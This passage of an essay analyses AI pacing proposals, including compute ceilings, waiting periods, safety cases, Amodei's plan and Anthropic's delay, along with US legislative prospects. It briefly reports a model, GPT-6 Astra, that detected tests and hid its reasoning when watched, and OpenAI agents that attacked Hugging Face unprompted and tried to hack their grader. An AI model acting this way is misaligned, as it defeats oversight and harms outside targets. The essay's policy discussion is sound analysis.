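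The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, also wants most of the extra time to come late. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that moving too fast is most dangerous once AI systems are doing much of the research, and that extra time is more useful then because the systems are good enough to help with alignment and governance.

This is a good argument against an early halt, but not against stopping in 2026. If researchers can learn as much from today's models as Amodei says, they could stop now and study them. One can reply, as Nora Belrose did in 2023, that the next generation will have problems this one lacks. That is probably true, but it will be just as true of every later generation, so it can't help anyone decide when to stop.

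Waiting for the most useful moment also assumes that developers will recognise it and manage to stop. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes work less well than expected. Governments would also have little time to negotiate at the last minute. They have no strong reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, and can more easily believe one that slows down now to its own disadvantage.

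Westover's other reason for stopping early is that a company's methods could be stolen. Even if a company with poor security decides not to build a dangerous model, someone else might steal its methods and build one. The danger therefore begins before the company has trained anything it would refuse to release.

### Time for society to adapt, and what people would give up

Nardo was more concerned with the economy than with alignment research. Nardo meant the 0.2 OOMs target to allow an "AI Summer Harvest", a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 would gradually spread through the economy until the economy reached a new equilibrium. People would have more money and leisure, and goods would be cheaper and better. Nardo thought society needs five to ten years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT, so faster growth in training compute would bring little extra benefit.

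Under Nardo's ceiling, permitted compute grows tenfold in five years. GPT-4 took roughly eleven times as much compute as GPT-3.5 by the estimates used here, so the ceiling allows about one such step every five years. That matches the faster end of Nardo's range for how long adaptation takes. Better training methods would add further steps in between.

A training limit would let people keep using existing models. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that businesses could keep finding new uses for these models and scientists could keep studying them. Rodriguez thinks today's models alone could transform medicine and the economy.

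The weak point is the claim that faster growth adds little. This is plausible for office software, which is only useful once companies have reorganised their work around it, but less plausible for scientific discoveries. A patient can benefit from a new drug without waiting for the rest of the economy to adapt, and some discoveries may need a stronger model than anyone has now. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay could mean that more people die before a cure arrives.

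How long a delay is justified depends heavily on one's estimate of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the total risk is 1%, removing all of it would justify a delay of little more than a year, whereas if the risk is 50%, removing just a tenth of it would justify a delay of several years. The calculation counts only the deaths of people alive today. Including future generations would favour a longer delay, while including the illness and poverty that AI might relieve would favour a shorter one.

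### How the restriction would end

The simplest condition for ending a pause is a date. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months. Developers could have planned for that period, and inspectors could easily have checked whether it had passed. But a pause with a fixed end date ends whether or not researchers have learned anything.

A rising ceiling has the same weakness, spread over many years. The reader who asked Nardo why the ceiling should rise at a fixed rate suggested that it might relieve some of the pressure from industry, allow advanced AI within people's lifetimes, or make the plan look reasonable to politicians. All three reasons concern what people would accept, and none implies that a model 58% larger than last year's maximum is safe.

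If the restriction ends only on proof of safety, when it ends depends on the risk people worry about, but someone has to judge the proof. In a safety case, the developer argues that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control, and outside auditors decide whether they believe it. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to use their own judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, though strict auditors could also keep the restriction in place for too long.

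OpenAI's pause in training GPT-6 Astra is an example of a company acting as its own judge, with no condition that the model had to meet before the pause ended. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the pause lasted a little over two weeks, after which OpenAI released the model to a limited group. Rodriguez explains that the model was extremely good at hacking, and that OpenAI used the time to improve security and run more tests. In about half of those tests, Astra could tell it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told it was being read. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

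The AI Futures Project would replace the company's judgement with a numerical limit on risk. Several independent groups would estimate the risk of continuing to operate each company, and the government would require the weighted average of their estimates to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. Three companies running at that limit for a year and a half would create a total risk of about 40%, compared with 75% at full speed. The project considers the 40% figure achievable if the United States acts alone, but admits that the limit is enormously high by the standards of aviation. It also has no established way to measure this risk, so two honest assessors could easily differ by more than the limit itself.

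Congress could also tie the end of a pause to new regulations instead of a date or a test. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause other advanced development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The pause would last until politicians agreed on the rules, and what happened afterward would depend on how good those rules were.

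### Developers who have not caught up

A halt preserves developers' current ranking. One of Nardo's readers predicted that developers without an equivalent of GPT-4 would refuse to sign. Another replied that nuclear non-proliferation worked even though the treaty let existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The first reader answered that the nuclear powers could threaten other countries with embargo, invasion or annihilation, whereas OpenAI could not use GPT-4 to enforce its monopoly, and that most of the countries outside the treaty built nuclear weapons anyway.

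Slowing growth is slightly better for latecomers if the ceiling starts at the size of the largest existing model. A company whose best model is a tenth of that size can keep growing at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, after which everyone is held to the same limit. If its models grow by 0.5 OOMs a year and the ceiling rises by 0.2, it would catch up in about three years. The leader can't use its advantage to pull further ahead, but it keeps its best model and the customers that model attracted.

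If the compute ceiling starts below what was used to train the largest existing model, no other developer can match the leader for years. Leaving that model in use therefore rewards the leader for having gone ahead. Forcing the leader to withdraw it would remove this advantage, but would also give the leader a strong reason to fight the law, making it much harder to pass.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

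In September 2026 Amodei proposed a third course, in which developers continue training but must show at each stage that safety has kept up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that since the summer AI had been helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had become much faster. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked targets without being asked to, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

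Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the access of an employee. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to reach agreement with China. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published on 30 November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they could not.

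The second essay sets out five principles for American legislation:

1. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models and could block dangerous ones.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
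5. An agency would control the pace of the frontier as a whole.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei considered two ways to implement the fifth principle. The law could limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, or it could forbid them to train and deploy models above a certain capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the agency could block a model even if it posed no imminent danger.

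These checkpoints would catch a very capable model trained with little compute, which a ceiling would miss. But like any limit on capability, they may take effect only after the company has the model.

#### The waiting period

The fourth principle is the closest thing in the plan to a limit on the speed of AI development. Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to make future models more capable. An agency could extend the wait substantially, though the company could probably use the model for safety research in the meantime. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away.

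How much this would slow a company depends on how much its newest model contributes to research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up comes from AI doing research. If so, a complete ban on AI help would cut the pace by 40%, from twice the old rate to about 1.2 times. The waiting period would slow research less, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The estimate is hard to check, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

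#### What Anthropic has done by itself

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable.

It has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security and plans to move more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for part of the lost time.

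If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.2 in six weeks. A developer that started six weeks late and never caught up would always train with about a sixth less compute than it otherwise would have. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for longer than six weeks, from February to June 2026, but this delayed a release and not a training run.

### Slowing down in fog

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, compared Amodei's position in his first essay to slowing from 90 km/h to about 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He argued that a driver who can't see the precipice needs to stop. After Amodei's second essay, Häggström (2026) revised the 50 km/h to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

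The revision is based on a short calculation. Suppose it takes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI. If each generation is delayed by 14 days, the company gains 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation applies to the longer delays others have proposed.

| Wait before a new model may help build its successor | Proposed by | Most it could add over six generations |
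|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, for itself | 12 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei, for American law | 12 to 18 months |
| 6 months | Westover | 3 years |
| 9 months | AI Futures Project | 4.5 years |

These are upper limits, because they assume no progress happens during the wait, and Häggström also thinks six generations may be far too many. Even at these limits, Amodei's legal wait would provide only the lower end of the "year or two" he considers valuable, and Anthropic's own wait would provide far less. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and said they would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

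The metaphor is right that slowing down alone doesn't prevent the accident, since a driver who halves their speed still goes over the edge, only in twice the time. Slowing helps only if the driver uses the extra time to find the edge or improve the brakes, which is what Amodei expects alignment research and embedded evaluators to do. He and Häggström therefore disagree mostly about whether researchers can identify the danger while development continues. Amodei thinks they learn about it by building and studying stronger models, while Häggström thinks they may not get a warning before it is too late.

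Stopping has its own difficulty because several companies are developing AI, while the metaphor has only one car in the fog. If Anthropic stops and OpenAI continues, the danger remains. Häggström argues on moral grounds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. He supports stopping unilaterally and raising awareness. Whether that would reduce the total risk depends on whether other companies would follow and how much of a lead the stopping company gives up. Amodei will not impose the longer waits on Anthropic without a law that binds its competitors too.

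### Stricter kinds of pacing

The AI Futures Project offers four ways to slow American developers, some of which differ little from a halt. The first is a temporary stop, in which the government would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The project sees this as a stopgap that needs almost no preparation.

The second allows some research. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. They would publish the code and results of everything done with the safety share, so that auditors wouldn't have to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would pay for the whole experiment and share the benefit with every competitor. Companies would also have to stop training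 on customers' data and buying text written by AI, since otherwise an outside firm could do part of the forbidden capabilities work for them.

Suppose a company uses 44% of its compute to serve customers, as one estimate had OpenAI doing in early 2025, and the rest for research and training. The rule would cut the research and training share from 56% to 5%, about elevenfold. If the company's total compute kept growing fivefold a year, the 5% would equal its old research and training budget after a year and a half. If the published safety work also helped capabilities as much as another 5% would, as the project assumes, recovery would take about a year. A fixed percentage therefore causes a large setback followed by growth at the old rate, much like a halt lasting as long as the recovery. To slow growth permanently, the government would have to keep tightening the percentages.

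The project likewise points out that most of the time gained comes at fairly low levels of capability, when it is worth least. Its third option, the nine-month wait, does better because it has little effect while AI contributes little to research and a large effect once AI does most of it. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself could also accept this rule more easily, because they would expect it to cause little delay. The project considers its fourth option, the limit on monthly risk, ideal but easy for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

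Its members are confident that strict pacing should start by the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict pacing today, but all want companies to try a mild version now so that auditors can learn the job.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would not slow AI development until there was a clearer sign of danger. It wants analysts to specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move people and compute into new applications or safety work. This spares companies a restriction that may prove unnecessary, but it relies on analysts choosing the right thresholds and companies reporting honestly when they cross them.

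### Whether anyone can check the delay

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides what counts as capabilities work, which must wait 14 days, and what counts as safety work, which need not. In a 26 October filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently postponed pretraining by more than a month. The filing described the delay as a business risk, but five weeks later Amodei presented it as a safety measure.

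Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The filing is therefore some evidence that the delay is real, but not of its exact length or what it achieved. The embedded evaluators could establish both if they had full access and were free to publish their findings. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the first essay calls them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Having them confirm the start date would take the company little effort.

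The larger weakness is that Anthropic decides when to resume. Westover is right that a delay that sets the company back now is more convincing than a promise to stop later, but it will convince other companies only if they can see it.

### Objections from the industry

Many of Amodei's critics think he wants the law to hold back his competitors. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that rules designed for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could block it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said laboratories should police themselves without needing permission or a cartel. Since 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

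The suspicion has some basis. Amodei writes that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of a rival's lead. But it would also use up much of Anthropic's lead whenever Anthropic was ahead, so a company that expected to stay in front would have more to lose from such a rule than to gain. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, says that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument about AI is happening in public.

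Draft legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress defines frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about 1% of what the largest runs now use. A critic quoted in HotAir takes this as proof that the rules would cover smaller firms, but a definition based on the largest runs would miss most of Anthropic's own 2026 models. The 10^25 FLOP threshold would be a drastic limit only if the law also banned training above it.

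The most serious objection is that American law would not bind China. HotAir reports that China's state-run Global Times dismissed Amodei's first essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. A gap on a single index is weak evidence of who would be ahead in a year. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. On that estimate, the United States could stay ahead through Amodei's waiting periods and perhaps a halt of several months, but not through the five-year halt in the first table unless China joined it.

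### What Congress might pass

Anthropic's critics on the safety side object to its lobbying in Washington. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are under current law. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI made a similar criticism after Amodei's second essay. He agreed with many of its proposals, but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would have restricted the government's power to block models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a restriction contradicts Amodei's fifth principle. One of Anthropic's lobbyists has since promised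 to revise the draft, and the revision will be better evidence of the company's intentions than either essay.

The midterm elections of November 2026 made some legislation more likely. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If all of them supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder. It takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, so Democrats would have to win over 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Trump has rejected the call to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

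Public opinion is less of an obstacle. Wiblin cites polls in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and in which four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, would keep safety rules even if they slowed development. Those answers show support for slower progress in general, but not that voters would accept a halt once companies and investors had explained what they would lose. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions that one incoming member, William Lawrence of Michigan, has called for a pause on AI development, but the firm expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

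Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international agreements, though less so about domestic regulation. He warns against treating today's politics as fixed, because political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform people's lives. That is a reason to prepare detailed plans, including plans for a halt that could not pass now.

Wiblin suggests a more modest law that might attract enough Republicans. It would forbid companies to train more powerful models until they had fixed their security. China may be able to steal the parameters of American models, and nobody in Congress likes that. The law would stop only the companies that failed to meet the requirement, and its exit condition would be easier to test than a safety case because the government could hire people to try to break in.
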